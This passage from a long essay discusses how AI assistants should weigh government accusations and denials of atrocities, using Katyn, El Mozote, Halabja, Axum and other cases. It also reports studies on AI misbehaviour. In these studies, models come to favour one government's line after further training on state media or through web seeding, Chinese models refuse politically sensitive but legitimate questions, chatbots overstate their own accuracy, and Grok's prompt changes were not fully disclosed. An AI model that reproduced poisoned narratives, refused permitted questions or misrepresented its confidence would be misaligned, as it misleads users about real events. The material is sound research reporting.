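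| A vote to recognise a genocide | That most of the legislators voting supported the motion | Whether they examined any evidence |
| A legal determination by a ministry | That officials applied a definition and reached a conclusion | Whether the accused could reply, and whether ministers followed their lawyers |

A denial without details barely changes the probability that an accusation is true, because both guilty and innocent governments issue such denials. If guilty governments deny an accusation 95% of the time and innocent ones always do, a denial lowers the probability of guilt from 80% to about 79%. A detailed denial can change it much more, because investigators can check the details. If an army says its nearest unit was forty kilometres away and satellite images confirm this, the accusation may no longer be credible.

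Admissions also need some care. If an army blames a massacre on a few drunken recruits, its admission that the killing happened is credible, but blaming the recruits protects their commanders, so that claim needs separate evidence.

### When a government keeps investigators out

A refusal to admit investigators is weak evidence of guilt. Suppose guilty governments refuse 90% of the time and innocent ones refuse 50% of the time, perhaps out of pride or because the area is still a battlefield. A refusal then multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, which raises an even chance to 64%. If a government never lets foreign investigators in, its refusal is even weaker evidence.

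A government's refusal to admit investigators affects what kind of proof others can reasonably demand. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice said that a state unable to get evidence from another's territory should be allowed "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". So when a government keeps investigators out, as Myanmar did, an assistant should give refugees' accounts and satellite images their full weight.

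Letting investigators in does not prove innocence either. The Nazis repainted the Theresienstadt ghetto and deported thousands of its inmates before showing a Red Cross delegate around in June 1944, and he wrote a favourable report.

### Four official accounts

On 13 April 1943 German radio announced that troops had found the bodies of thousands of Polish officers in the Katyn forest, near Smolensk, and accused the Soviet Union of shooting them. Moscow replied that the Germans had captured the men in 1941 and killed them. When Poland's government in exile asked the Red Cross to investigate, Stalin broke off relations with it. The Soviet Union stuck to this account until April 1990, when it admitted that its own secret police had killed the men. In 1992 Russia released the Politburo's order of 5 March 1940, which had led to the shooting of nearly 22,000 Polish prisoners at Katyn and elsewhere.

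The accusation was open to doubt in 1943 because it came from Nazi Germany and many of the bullets were German-made. But the prisoners' letters home had stopped in the spring of 1940, more than a year before German troops reached the area, and the diaries and newspapers on the bodies ended at about the same time. Even if the Germans had planted the papers, they could not have stopped the letters. Stalin had also told Polish leaders in 1941 that the missing men might have fled to Manchuria. Owen O'Malley, Britain's ambassador to the exiled Polish government, weighed this evidence in a secret dispatch in May 1943 and concluded that the Soviets were probably guilty. The British government did not say so publicly because it needed Stalin as an ally.

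In December 1981 the Atlacatl Battalion, a Salvadoran army unit trained by the United States, killed hundreds of villagers in and around El Mozote. Raymond Bonner of the New York Times and Alma Guillermoprieto of the Washington Post reached the area with guerrilla escorts, saw remains and interviewed survivors. Their reports appeared on 27 January 1982. The Salvadoran government denied the massacre. Thomas Enders, a senior American diplomat, told Congress that no evidence confirmed that government forces had "systematically massacred civilians". He added that only about 300 people had lived there.

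Enders relied on two embassy officials who had flown over the area and talked to refugees nearby but never reached the village. His population figure was also weak evidence, because the soldiers had killed people in several neighbouring hamlets. In 1992 forensic anthropologists exhumed at least 143 people from one building in El Mozote, 131 of them children under 12. A United Nations truth commission confirmed the army's responsibility the next year, and El Salvador's president apologised in 2012.

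An assistant could have given a better answer than Enders did in February 1982: "Two reporters saw bodies near El Mozote, and survivors say soldiers killed hundreds of people. The US government says it has found no evidence of a systematic massacre, but its investigators did not reach the village."

The Iraqi air force attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with chemical weapons on 16 March 1988 and killed thousands of people. A week later the US State Department condemned Iraq but added that there were indications Iran might also have fired chemical shells. At the time, the United States favoured Iraq in the Iran-Iraq War. In May the UN Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons in the war without saying who had used them.

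Iranian troops and their Kurdish allies had just taken Halabja, so Iraq had the clearer reason to bomb it. Survivors described aircraft, and UN specialists had confirmed Iraqi chemical attacks in earlier years. The State Department published no comparable evidence about Iran. Captured Iraqi documents later strengthened the case against Iraq, and in January 2010 an Iraqi court sentenced General Ali Hassan al-Majid to death for the attack.

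The Kuwaiti incubator story was a false accusation. In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, a 15-year-old girl introduced only as Nayirah told a group of US congressmen that she had seen Iraqi soldiers take babies out of incubators and leave them to die on the floor. President George H. W. Bush repeated the story. In December Amnesty International reported that more than 300 premature babies had died this way. It withdrew the claim in April 1991, after its investigators visited Kuwait and found no reliable evidence for it. In January 1992 the journalist John MacArthur revealed that Nayirah was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador to Washington.

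The congressmen had heard the incubator story from an unsworn witness whose surname the organisers withheld. A public relations firm working for a group funded mainly by Kuwait's government had helped prepare her. Nobody outside Kuwait could inspect the hospitals, including Amnesty, whose support made the story seem independently confirmed. Iraqi forces did torture and kill Kuwaiti civilians, so an assistant could have reported those abuses with confidence while attributing the incubator story to the people telling it.

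These cases are famous because officials were wrong, so they can't show how often governments lie, but they do suggest what to look for. Enders's statement was weak because the officials behind it had not reached the place, which anyone could have found out by asking how they knew. The evidence at Katyn was strong because part of it came from Polish families, whom neither Berlin nor Moscow controlled. Motive is a less useful guide, since the Germans wanted to split the Allies and were still telling the truth about who shot the officers.

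### The case for some deference

Governments can gather evidence that reporters can't. On 10 August 1995 Madeleine Albright, the American ambassador to the United Nations, showed the Security Council aerial photographs of freshly disturbed earth near Srebrenica. She said they probably showed mass graves, and exhumations later confirmed it. The photographs were some of the best evidence then available, and an assistant would have been wrong to dismiss them as American propaganda. They deserved weight because other people could examine them and later dig at the site. An assistant should give less weight to a claim based on intelligence that a government says it cannot share.

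Formal determinations can also rest on more research than most newspapers can do. Before the United States accused Myanmar's military of genocide, the State Department had commissioned interviews with more than 1,000 Rohingya refugees, and its lawyers compared the facts with the legal definition. But ministers don't always follow their lawyers. In January 2021 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced that China was committing genocide against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the Xinjiang region. Foreign Policy magazine then reported that the department's lawyers had found sufficient evidence of crimes against humanity but not of genocide. China rejects both accusations. An assistant should give a determination more weight when the government publishes its evidence and reasoning, because others can then check them for mistakes.

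Votes on whether to recognize a genocide deserve much less weight, as the Armenian case shows. From 1915 the Ottoman government deported its Armenian population, and perhaps a million or more people died in massacres and on forced marches. Turkey accepts that many Armenians died but attributes the deaths to wartime conditions, disease and fighting between communities, and denies any intent to destroy them. In 2007 a resolution calling the killings genocide stalled in the US House of Representatives after President George W. Bush warned that it would harm relations with Turkey, an important ally. The House passed a similar resolution in October 2019, weeks after Turkey had angered Congress by attacking Kurdish forces in Syria. President Biden called the killings genocide in April 2021.

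The evidence about 1915 had hardly changed between those dates. A better source is Hans von Wangenheim, Germany's ambassador in Constantinople, who reported to Berlin in July 1915 that the Ottoman government was trying to destroy the Armenians in its empire. Germany was the Ottomans' ally, so he had little reason to invent this, and a private dispatch like his is stronger evidence than thirty parliamentary votes a century later.

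A government's failure to recognise a genocide proves just as little about whether it happened. British governments have long said that courts should decide such questions, so Britain's non-recognition of the Armenian genocide does not mean that its officials examined the evidence and found it too weak. If a user asks which countries recognise the genocide, an assistant should list them, but it should rely on documents, testimony and historical research to answer whether the genocide happened.

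### How official positions enter a model

An assistant may repeat a government's position without knowing where it came from. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found 118 million articles from state media in two large collections of web text used to train language models. State media made up only about 0.2% of the English pages from 2025, but outlets under government control supplied 93% of those state media pages, up from 39% in 2013. The latest jump came mainly because editorially independent public broadcasters had started blocking web crawlers. The largest source in English was the United States, not Russia or China.

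The shares are much higher in languages with little text online. State media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, and controlled outlets accounted for more than half of those pages. The figure covers every country's state media, so it does not measure Chinese propaganda alone. Still, a model learning about Xinjiang from Uyghur text would get an unusually large share of that text from governments.

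Official text also spreads beyond official websites. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared a collection of Chinese training text with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Extensive overlap appeared in 1.64% of the documents, and in up to 24% of those mentioning certain political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking official sites would miss most of them.

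The researchers trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, further on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, nearly 80% of its answers in Chinese about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on 64,000 articles answered that China was a democracy. Waight and colleagues also found that commercial models tended to give more favourable answers about governments of countries with little media freedom when answering in those countries' own languages. These tests mostly measured attitudes to leaders and institutions, so they don't show how much the same training would change an answer about a massacre.

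Some publishers appear to be writing for AI models. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 English pages from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. That is a tiny part of an archive that adds about two billion items a month, and developers may filter the pages out. DFRLab got a Llama model to reproduce, almost word for word, an article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. It could not do the same with material from another Russian operation, which had nearly 10,000 pages in the archive. The archive saved mostly empty pages from a Chinese network because of how the network had built its sites.

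State media can also influence an AI system's answers through live search. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) reports that when people used their national language, AI systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same share of traffic. The state outlets received about as many citations as their traffic would predict, while the commercial ones received far fewer. Li and colleagues found that giving a model articles from a country's state media moved its answers on territorial disputes towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English.

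Once an assistant has traced a claim to its first publisher, it should also check who owns that publisher. If only one government's outlets report an atrocity, the assistant should say so in its answer.

### What the law requires of models

China regulates chatbots' political answers directly. Pan and Xu describe the country's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. Article 4 bans content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the regulator before the public can use a service that might influence opinion. Article 21 sets penalties. By November 2025, 611 services had completed the mandatory registration, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

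Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused 10% to 60% of the questions, while the others refused no more than 3%. The gap narrowed on less sensitive subjects. It was much larger than the difference between Chinese and English prompts to the same model, so the language of the training text is unlikely to explain all of it. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison does not prove regulation caused the refusals.

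*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares political requests that differ only in the country they concern. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse a request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional place, a difference that general caution would not produce.

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would write social media posts based on factual statements critical of China, including some about Tiananmen and detention in Xinjiang. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 18% of these requests, compared with 96% for harmless political claims. Another Chinese model, GLM 5.2, showed no such sharp drop, so a model's country of origin does not determine how it will behave.

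On Xinjiang, an assistant free to answer could say that China has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims, and that the UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity. It should add that China describes the camps as vocational training centres set up to counter extremism, and that the United States calls China's treatment of the Uyghurs genocide.

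Chatbots that don't refuse to answer may still omit important facts. The American Security Project's 2025 *ASP Report on CCP Propaganda in U.S. AI Responses* examined popular chatbots, most of them American, and found that several called the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square an "incident" or "clash" and left out that the army had killed civilians. Chinese text in the training data might explain this in an American product, but Chinese law doesn't. Beijing's mayor reported in June 1989 that more than 200 civilians had died in what the government called a counter-revolutionary riot. His figure may be far too low, but it shows that even the Chinese government has acknowledged civilian deaths.

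An executive order President Trump signed in July 2025 requires U.S. federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, but it does not regulate what chatbots say to private users. Under the order, models that agencies buy should prioritize historical accuracy and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". An assistant that followed that wording could give good answers about atrocities. But officials decide what counts as neutral, so a company that wants federal contracts may soften answers that embarrass them.

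Many European countries punish the denial of some genocides. A 2008 European Union decision requires member states to criminalise the denial of genocide when it is likely to incite violence or hatred against a racial, religious or ethnic group. States may limit this to crimes established by a court's final decision. In November 2025 French prosecutors extended an investigation of the social network X to posts in which Grok repeated a claim made by Holocaust deniers about the gas chambers at Auschwitz.

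Such laws mostly forbid false statements about crimes that courts have established, while China's rules can suppress true statements. They can still restrict too much speech. In 2015 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland had violated a Turkish politician's freedom of expression by convicting him for calling the Armenian genocide an "international lie". An assistant should affirm the Holocaust because the evidence is overwhelming, whether or not a law requires it. Where a law prevents an accurate answer, an assistant does better to decline openly than to state the government's version as fact.

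### How chatbots did in tests

The oldest of these results dates from October 2023 and is now weak evidence about current products. *Stochastic lies*, published in the Harvard Misinformation Review, reports how three chatbots answered 28 questions linked to Russian disinformation about the war in Ukraine. Depending on the chatbot, 27% to 44% of answers differed at least partly from what experts considered accurate. All three consistently rejected the claim that Ukraine had made up the massacre at Bucha, a town near Kyiv where Russian forces killed civilians in 2022. But Google's Bard treated the accusation that Ukraine had committed genocide in the Donbas, its eastern region, as a matter for debate.

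By April 2025 the results were better. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, from the same journal, examined 416 answers from four chatbots. Only 5% supported a Kremlin falsehood, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Nearly all the citations came in reply to narrow questions about details that serious news outlets had not covered. The researchers concluded that gaps in reliable coverage explained the citations better than deliberate seeding did. The two explanations overlap, because someone who wants to mislead chatbots has most to gain by publishing on subjects that nobody else covers.

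In NPR and NewsGuard's propaganda test, published in August 2026, six chatbots debunked the false stories roughly three-quarters of the time. Half the questions were worded as if the false story were true. The AI summaries at the top of search results did worse, and those from Microsoft's Bing failed most of the time. Some answers also put the correction where readers might miss it. For example, Meta AI repeated a fake report about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France, and its answer did not cast doubt on the report until the sixth paragraph.

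The test was in English and used popular chatbots in the United States. The same month, NewsGuard audited seven Chinese chatbots and found that they failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer (Lin and Blachez, 2026, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*).

An Armenian test seems to contradict the good news. In *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*, Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan (2026) report for the news outlet CivilNet that four chatbots gave false answers in 11 of 24 replies to one question. The question did not concern an atrocity, but whether internationally known artists had criticised Armenia's prime minister, a story that had spread through fake videos of rock stars.

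CivilNet tested six other false stories in the same way. Across all seven, the chatbots gave 12 wrong answers to neutral questions, about 7%. Excluding the question about artists, one of the 144 remaining answers was wrong. When asked to argue for a false story as an analyst, the chatbots produced propaganda 53% of the time.

The failure still matters for atrocity claims because an accusation about a remote village can have just as little reliable coverage the day after an attack.

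## Matching the wording of an answer to the evidence

Two AI assistants can have the same evidence and trust each source to the same degree, yet leave readers believing very different things if one writes "soldiers killed more than 100 civilians" and the other writes "there have been claims of civilian casualties".

### The procedure

Suppose a user asks whether Eritrean troops massacred civilians in the town of Axum in November 2020. Eritrea's army was then fighting on the Ethiopian government's side in a war in Tigray, Ethiopia's northernmost region. The assistant can work through the question in this order.

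1. Split the claim into its parts. The user is asking about an event and a perpetrator. "Massacre" also implies that the dead were civilians or prisoners, and most people who ask will want to know how many died and whether it was a crime.

2. Find the strongest finding on each part. Amnesty International interviewed 41 survivors and witnesses and reported in February 2021 that Eritrean soldiers had killed hundreds of civilians. Human Rights Watch published similar findings a week later. In November 2021 a joint investigation by the UN human rights office and Ethiopia's own human rights commission concluded that Eritrean soldiers had killed more than 100 civilians. That is probably the strongest finding, because the two bodies had different loyalties and had to agree on the text.

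3. Note the standard of proof behind it. The joint investigation needed only reasonable grounds to believe.

4. Check for later findings, including reversals. In May 2021 Ethiopia's attorney general's office suggested that most of the dead had been fighters. Less than two weeks later it reported that Eritrean troops had killed 110 civilians. An assistant that found only the earlier statement would misreport Ethiopia's position.

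5. Choose own voice or attribution for each part. The event and the perpetrator can go in the assistant's own voice. Some survivors may have spoken to several of these investigators, so the findings overlap, but Ethiopian prosecutors had little reason to invent a charge against an ally. (Blaming foreign troops did spare Ethiopian ones, so their silence about Ethiopian soldiers proves much less.) Eritrea's denial needs attribution.

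6. Tell the user what would change the answer. "More evidence may emerge" is useless because it is always true. The assistant should name the evidence.

The resulting answer might be, "Yes, Eritrean soldiers killed more than 100 civilians in Axum in late November 2020. Human rights groups, Ethiopian prosecutors and a joint UN–Ethiopian investigation reached that conclusion, though Eritrea denies it. Amnesty International believes hundreds died. Deliberately killing civilians in a war is a war crime, but no international court has tried anyone for these killings. Exhumations could change the number, and Eritrean army records could show who gave the orders."

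If a user wants one line, the assistant can give just the first two sentences. It leaves the standard of proof out of the answer because the standard affected only how confident the assistant should be. It would need to include the standard if it relied on the investigation for a legal label.

Hedging a claim with "probably" expresses less confidence in it, while attributing it with "a UN inquiry found" identifies who made it without showing whether the assistant believes it. When the reader needs to know both the source and the assistant's confidence, the assistant can write, "A UN inquiry found that the army did it, and the evidence it published is strong."

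### From evidence to wording

The examples below return to the imaginary town.

| State of the evidence | Suitable wording | Too much hedging | Too little hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged by one party, unchecked | "The rebels say the army killed civilians in the town yesterday. Nobody independent has checked this yet." | "There is no evidence of any killings." | "The army killed civilians yesterday." |
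| Separate witnesses agree, no physical evidence yet | "Soldiers probably killed civilians in the town. Two newspapers found different survivors who describe the same shootings." | "Unverified rumours are circulating." | "Soldiers carried out a massacre on their general's orders." |
| Killing clear, perpetrator disputed on balanced evidence | "Gunmen killed dozens of civilians. The army and a militia blame each other, and the evidence so far favours neither." | "It is unclear what happened in the town." | "The army killed dozens of civilians." |
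| Graves, images and testimony agree | "Soldiers killed at least 200 civilians in the town. The army denies it." | "Activists allege that some people died." | "Soldiers killed 600 civilians." (the top of the range) |
| UN inquiry applies a legal label | "Soldiers killed at least 200 civilians. A UN inquiry found reasonable grounds to believe this was a crime against humanity, and no court has ruled." | "The UN has accused the army of killing civilians." | "The UN has proved a crime against humanity." |
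| Facts settled, specialists divided on intent | "The army killed these people because of their ethnicity. Specialists disagree about whether its commanders meant to destroy the group or drive it out." | "Experts disagree about the killings." | "It was genocide." |
| Established by courts in a final judgment | "The army committed genocide, as an international court ruled." | "Some judges have described the events as genocide." | "Every officer in that army is guilty of genocide." |

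Most of the over-hedged answers extend doubt about one part of a claim to the other parts. In "The army allegedly killed 200 civilians", a reader can't tell whether the doubt is about who did the killing, how many died or whether they were civilians. "Somebody killed about 200 civilians, probably the army" makes clear that the number is approximate and the army's responsibility is probable but not certain.

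Each additional hedge weakens a claim further. "Reports suggest that soldiers may possibly have fired" has three hedges, and a reader who takes each to mean about 70% and multiplies will end up near 34%. The verb of attribution matters too. "Said" is neutral, "claimed" invites disbelief and "admitted" implies guilt, so an assistant that writes that survivors "claimed" and the army "said" is favoring the army's account.

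### Words for uncertainty

US intelligence agencies and climate scientists have both tried to standardize what words like "likely" mean. The agencies use Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which sets their analytic standards. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has its own scale.

| Wording | ICD 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
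| Almost certain (IPCC: virtually certain) | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance (IPCC: about as likely as not) | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance (IPCC: exceptionally unlikely) | 1–5% | 0–1% |

If there is a 60% chance that an army's commanders meant to destroy a group, an American intelligence analyst would call that intent "likely" and a climate scientist would call it "about as likely as not". An assistant can't assume that its reader has either profession's scale in mind.

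The IPCC and ICD 203 both separate likelihood from confidence in the underlying evidence. The IPCC bases confidence on how robust the evidence is and how well it agrees. ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. The distinction is useful for atrocity claims. The day after an attack, an assistant might put the likelihood that the army was responsible at 70% based on one video, and the figure might still be 70% after a year of investigation. The first estimate could change within hours, so the assistant should say how thin the evidence is when giving it.

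ICD 203 has no term for 100% likelihood, which suits forecasts but not settled history. For example, it would be a mistake to write that the Holocaust "almost certainly" happened.

Readers understand words for likelihood less precisely than writers hope. In 1951 American intelligence analysts called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office responsible, had meant about a 65% chance. The colleagues who had agreed to the phrase later told him they had meant anything from 20% to 80%.

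David Budescu and colleagues later tested the IPCC's probability terms on the public in 24 countries and 17 languages, and published the results in 2014. People consistently read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their readings were closer to the intended meaning when the sentence included the numerical range beside the word.

This suggests that an assistant should rarely hedge findings that are nearly certain. If readers take "very likely" to mean about two in three, "soldiers very likely killed these people" can understate a finding that is 95% certain. The same tendency helps denials, since readers told "it is very unlikely that the villagers staged it" will think staging more probable than it is. Numbers beside the words would help, but a percentage also implies a measurement. "Very likely (over 90%)" is reasonable when several kinds of evidence identify the perpetrator.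 For a general's private intentions, an assistant should usually give the competing explanations and say which is stronger.

### Whether models' hedges match their accuracy

An assistant can follow a scale perfectly and still mislead if it misjudges its own accuracy. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people a model's answers to quiz questions with its usual explanations, and people overestimated how often the model was right. Longer explanations made readers more confident without making the answers more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the probability the model had internally assigned to its answer, readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So a long, detailed account of a massacre may persuade people partly because it is long.

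Models have some usable information about their own uncertainty, but their words often fail to convey it. Gabrielle Liu and colleagues found in *MetaFaith* (2025) that simply telling models to express uncertainty brought little improvement, while prompting them to reflect on their own confidence brought gains of up to 61% on the researchers' measure. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2026) found that GPT-4 and other models matched people's understanding of some probability words but not others, and that prompts in Chinese produced further differences.

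A model may overestimate its accuracy even after doing a task badly. Trent Cash and colleagues (2025) asked chatbots to identify 20 hand-drawn sketches and to estimate their scores before and after the task. Google's Gemini predicted that it would get about 10 right, averaged fewer than one, and afterwards estimated that it had got about 14 right.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) attributes part of models' overconfidence to how developers grade them. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers the score. The paper proposes telling the model that a wrong answer loses points. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses nine, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure. The same arithmetic gives the threshold for stating an accusation as fact.

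OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, suggest how much this matters. o4-mini declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. o4-mini ranks higher if only right answers count, but it was right on about a quarter of the questions it answered, compared with nearly half for GPT-5-thinking-mini.

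These models are old, and the tests used questions with known answers. Questions about a disputed massacre may have no agreed answer for years, so researchers can't easily check a model's confidence about them. One common method is to ask a model the same question several times and treat agreement among its answers as a sign of confidence. This could go badly wrong with disputed atrocities, because a model that has learned one government's account from thousands of copied articles will repeat that account every time.

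### What the developers require

Anthropic's constitution for Claude dates from January 2026. The October 2025 text of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) covers similar topics, and OpenAI has revised it since. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update on 18 August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters for questions such as "Why did the army gas the town?" when nobody has shown that it did.

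xAI has published system prompts, the standing instructions that its Grok chatbot reads before a conversation. Fortune (2025) describes the July 2025 version, and an unofficial copy, *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), has further lines on searching and evidence.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed facts | Stay accurate and comprehensive on politically sensitive subjects | Be straightforward where there is no valid opposing view | Make "politically incorrect" claims if they are well substantiated |
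| Evidence | Follow it even against official bodies | Use reliable sources and favour the best-supported position | Prefer empirical evidence to anecdotes; assume subjective media views are biased |
| Balance | Represent several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking | Give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and evidence | Search for sources that represent all parties |
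| Left open | Whose agreement counts towards a consensus | What to do when acceptance and evidence diverge | How much weight each party's sources deserve |

None of the three developers sets a standard of proof for stating that an atrocity happened. University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* says that many parts of Anthropic's document offer broad principles instead of clear-cut rules. Shany, an international lawyer, was one of the critics of the Myanmar judgment.

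The gaps matter more for atrocity claims than for most subjects. If an accused government's view counts towards Anthropic's "empirical consensus", that government can prevent a consensus by issuing a denial. OpenAI's proportional rule works when people accept the account that the evidence supports, but in 1943 the Allied public mostly accepted Moscow's account of the Katyn massacre even though the evidence favoured Berlin's. An assistant could read xAI's preference for empirical evidence over anecdotes as a reason to discount survivors' testimony, which UN investigators regard as the most valuable information they get.

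OpenAI gives the most practical help with wording, through examples. In one, a user asks why one company wants to buy another. The good answer reports what sources suggest and adds that neither company has confirmed it. OpenAI rejects answers that state the motive as fact or dismiss the question as speculation. In another example, a user asks for the story of Tiananmen Square. A good answer calls the events of 1989 a massacre, and OpenAI counts both a refusal and a cheerful history of the square's monuments as violations.

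OpenAI also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. The order is sensible, but it doesn't specify how much worse each outcome is than the one before, so it doesn't determine how sure a model must be to answer without hedging. By default, OpenAI wants models to express uncertainty in ordinary language and avoid percentages unless someone asks for them, which is in tension with Budescu's results.

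Businesses that build on the models can change some of this. Anthropic lets them turn off balanced perspectives for purposes such as debate practice, and OpenAI lets developers have a model argue from one viewpoint.

Models don't always follow the rules their developers publish. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering 225 points in the Model Spec. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, with the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking at 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. The test can't show how a model would handle a disputed massacre, because it uses fewer than three everyday prompts per point and another OpenAI model does the grading. *SpecEval* (2025) examines whether several developers' models follow published rules.

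xAI's rules have also changed quickly. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how, by 11 July 2025, prompt changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions the newspaper asked. Two months before that, as PolitiFact recounts, Grok had brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa without anyone asking. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that a line xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts that July was missing from the history of its published prompts. So even a user who reads the published rules may not know which ones produced an answer.

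### Wikipedia's own-voice rule

Under Wikipedia's neutrality policy, editors should state uncontested facts from reliable sources directly, in what they call Wikipedia's voice, because attributing a plain fact makes it look like an opinion. They should not state "seriously contested assertions" as facts. When reliable sources conflict, editors should describe the dispute and give each view space in proportion to its prominence in those sources.

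In 2025 editors disagreed about how to apply the policy to an article titled "Gaza genocide". Its opening sentence described the subject, without attribution, as the "intentional, and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people" in Gaza by Israel. A UN commission of inquiry had found in September that Israel was committing genocide, and the International Association of Genocide Scholars had passed a resolution saying the same. Israel rejected the accusation and said it was fighting Hamas in self-defence, and no court had decided the question.

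Administrators locked the article in late October after repeated rewrites. In early November Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, wrote on the article's discussion page that it stated a highly contested claim in Wikipedia's voice and needed immediate attention. He proposed writing in the opening that governments, non-governmental organisations and legal bodies had variously made or rejected the accusation. Many editors objected that the policy weighs reliable sources, above all scholarship, and that governments' denials don't make a scholarly finding contested.

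The two sides mostly disagreed about whose dissent counts, which is the question Anthropic leaves open. The editors were right that a government's denial carries little weight without evidence. But some specialists in international law also doubted that the evidence proved genocidal intent, so it was fair to call the genocide label "contested". Wales's wording was still flawed, because it listed those who made the accusation beside those who rejected it, whether or not they had investigated, and opened with the dispute about the label instead of the deaths and destruction, which were much better established.

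Wikipedia is often near the top of an assistant's web search results. The opening sentence of an article on a contested atrocity is the outcome of an argument among volunteer editors, who may reverse it next month, so an assistant shouldn't repeat it as settled fact. The sources in the footnotes are a better basis for an answer.

### Reporting findings or reaching a conclusion

Some people think an assistant should only report who found what, because its own conclusion summarizes other people's findings and adds no evidence. A reader can check "a UN commission found reasonable grounds" against the commission's report in a minute, but can't check how a model weighed twenty sources. Judges sign their reasons and publish their dissents, whereas a model's verdict has no named author and can be reversed overnight by a changed prompt, as Grok's users discovered.

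The argument is stronger because AI assistants have so many users. Anthropic wants Claude to be wary of nudging people towards Claude's own views, because it talks to so many of them at once. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good for society, since that would make OpenAI a judge of morality on a very broad scale. That concerns instructions, not facts, but a company whose product announces which states have committed genocide would be in a similar position. Governments would also have more reason to pressure the company.

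The best counterargument is that reporting findings already involves judgment. An assistant has to choose which findings to include, which to put first, and whether to write that the army "said" or "claimed" something. If it lists a year-long forensic inquiry next to a ministry's press release without assessing either, the reader may well conclude that the question is open, even though the assistant had good reason to think otherwise. *The Epistemic Dangers of Journalistic Balance* describes broad agreement among journalism scholars that balance by default is "risky at best", and treats false balance as a problem for audiences as well as a lapse by journalists. Anthropic counts selective emphasis and misleading implication as forms of deception even when every statement is true.

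An assistant that only reports findings also can't help when there are none. A government that keeps investigators out and blocks a UN mandate could limit the assistant to answering "no official body has reached a conclusion", however many graves appear in satellite images. A list of findings doesn't answer a user who asked whether the massacre happened. Most users know less about the sources than the assistant does, so leaving them to weigh the list themselves does little for their independence.

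The case for only reporting others' findings is strongest when the question is which legal label applies. Courts and inquiries specialise in applying legal definitions, reasonable people disagree about intent, and a wrong verdict repeated to millions would be hard to undo. On this question, the assistant should begin with the findings and their standards of proof. If the user wants the assistant's own assessment, it should give one as a probability, with the best argument against it.

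An assistant should state a conclusion about whether people died and who killed them whenever the evidence supports one, and give the findings as its reasons. Unaccountable verdicts are less of a concern here because the reader can trace those reasons back to the graves, the names and the witnesses. Suppose a user asked in December 2021 whether a massacre had taken place in Axum. A list of positions would have accurately reported that Amnesty International said hundreds were killed, Ethiopian prosecutors said 110 and Eritrea said it never happened, but it would have left out the conclusion that the massacre did happen.

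## Stating a disputed death toll

Investigators of the Axum massacre agreed that Eritrean soldiers had killed civilians, but Ethiopian prosecutors counted 110 dead while Amnesty International believed there were hundreds. Gaps like this are common and often arise without anyone lying. Before an assistant treats two death tolls as rival claims, it should find out which deaths each one includes and how it was reached.

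### What a figure counts

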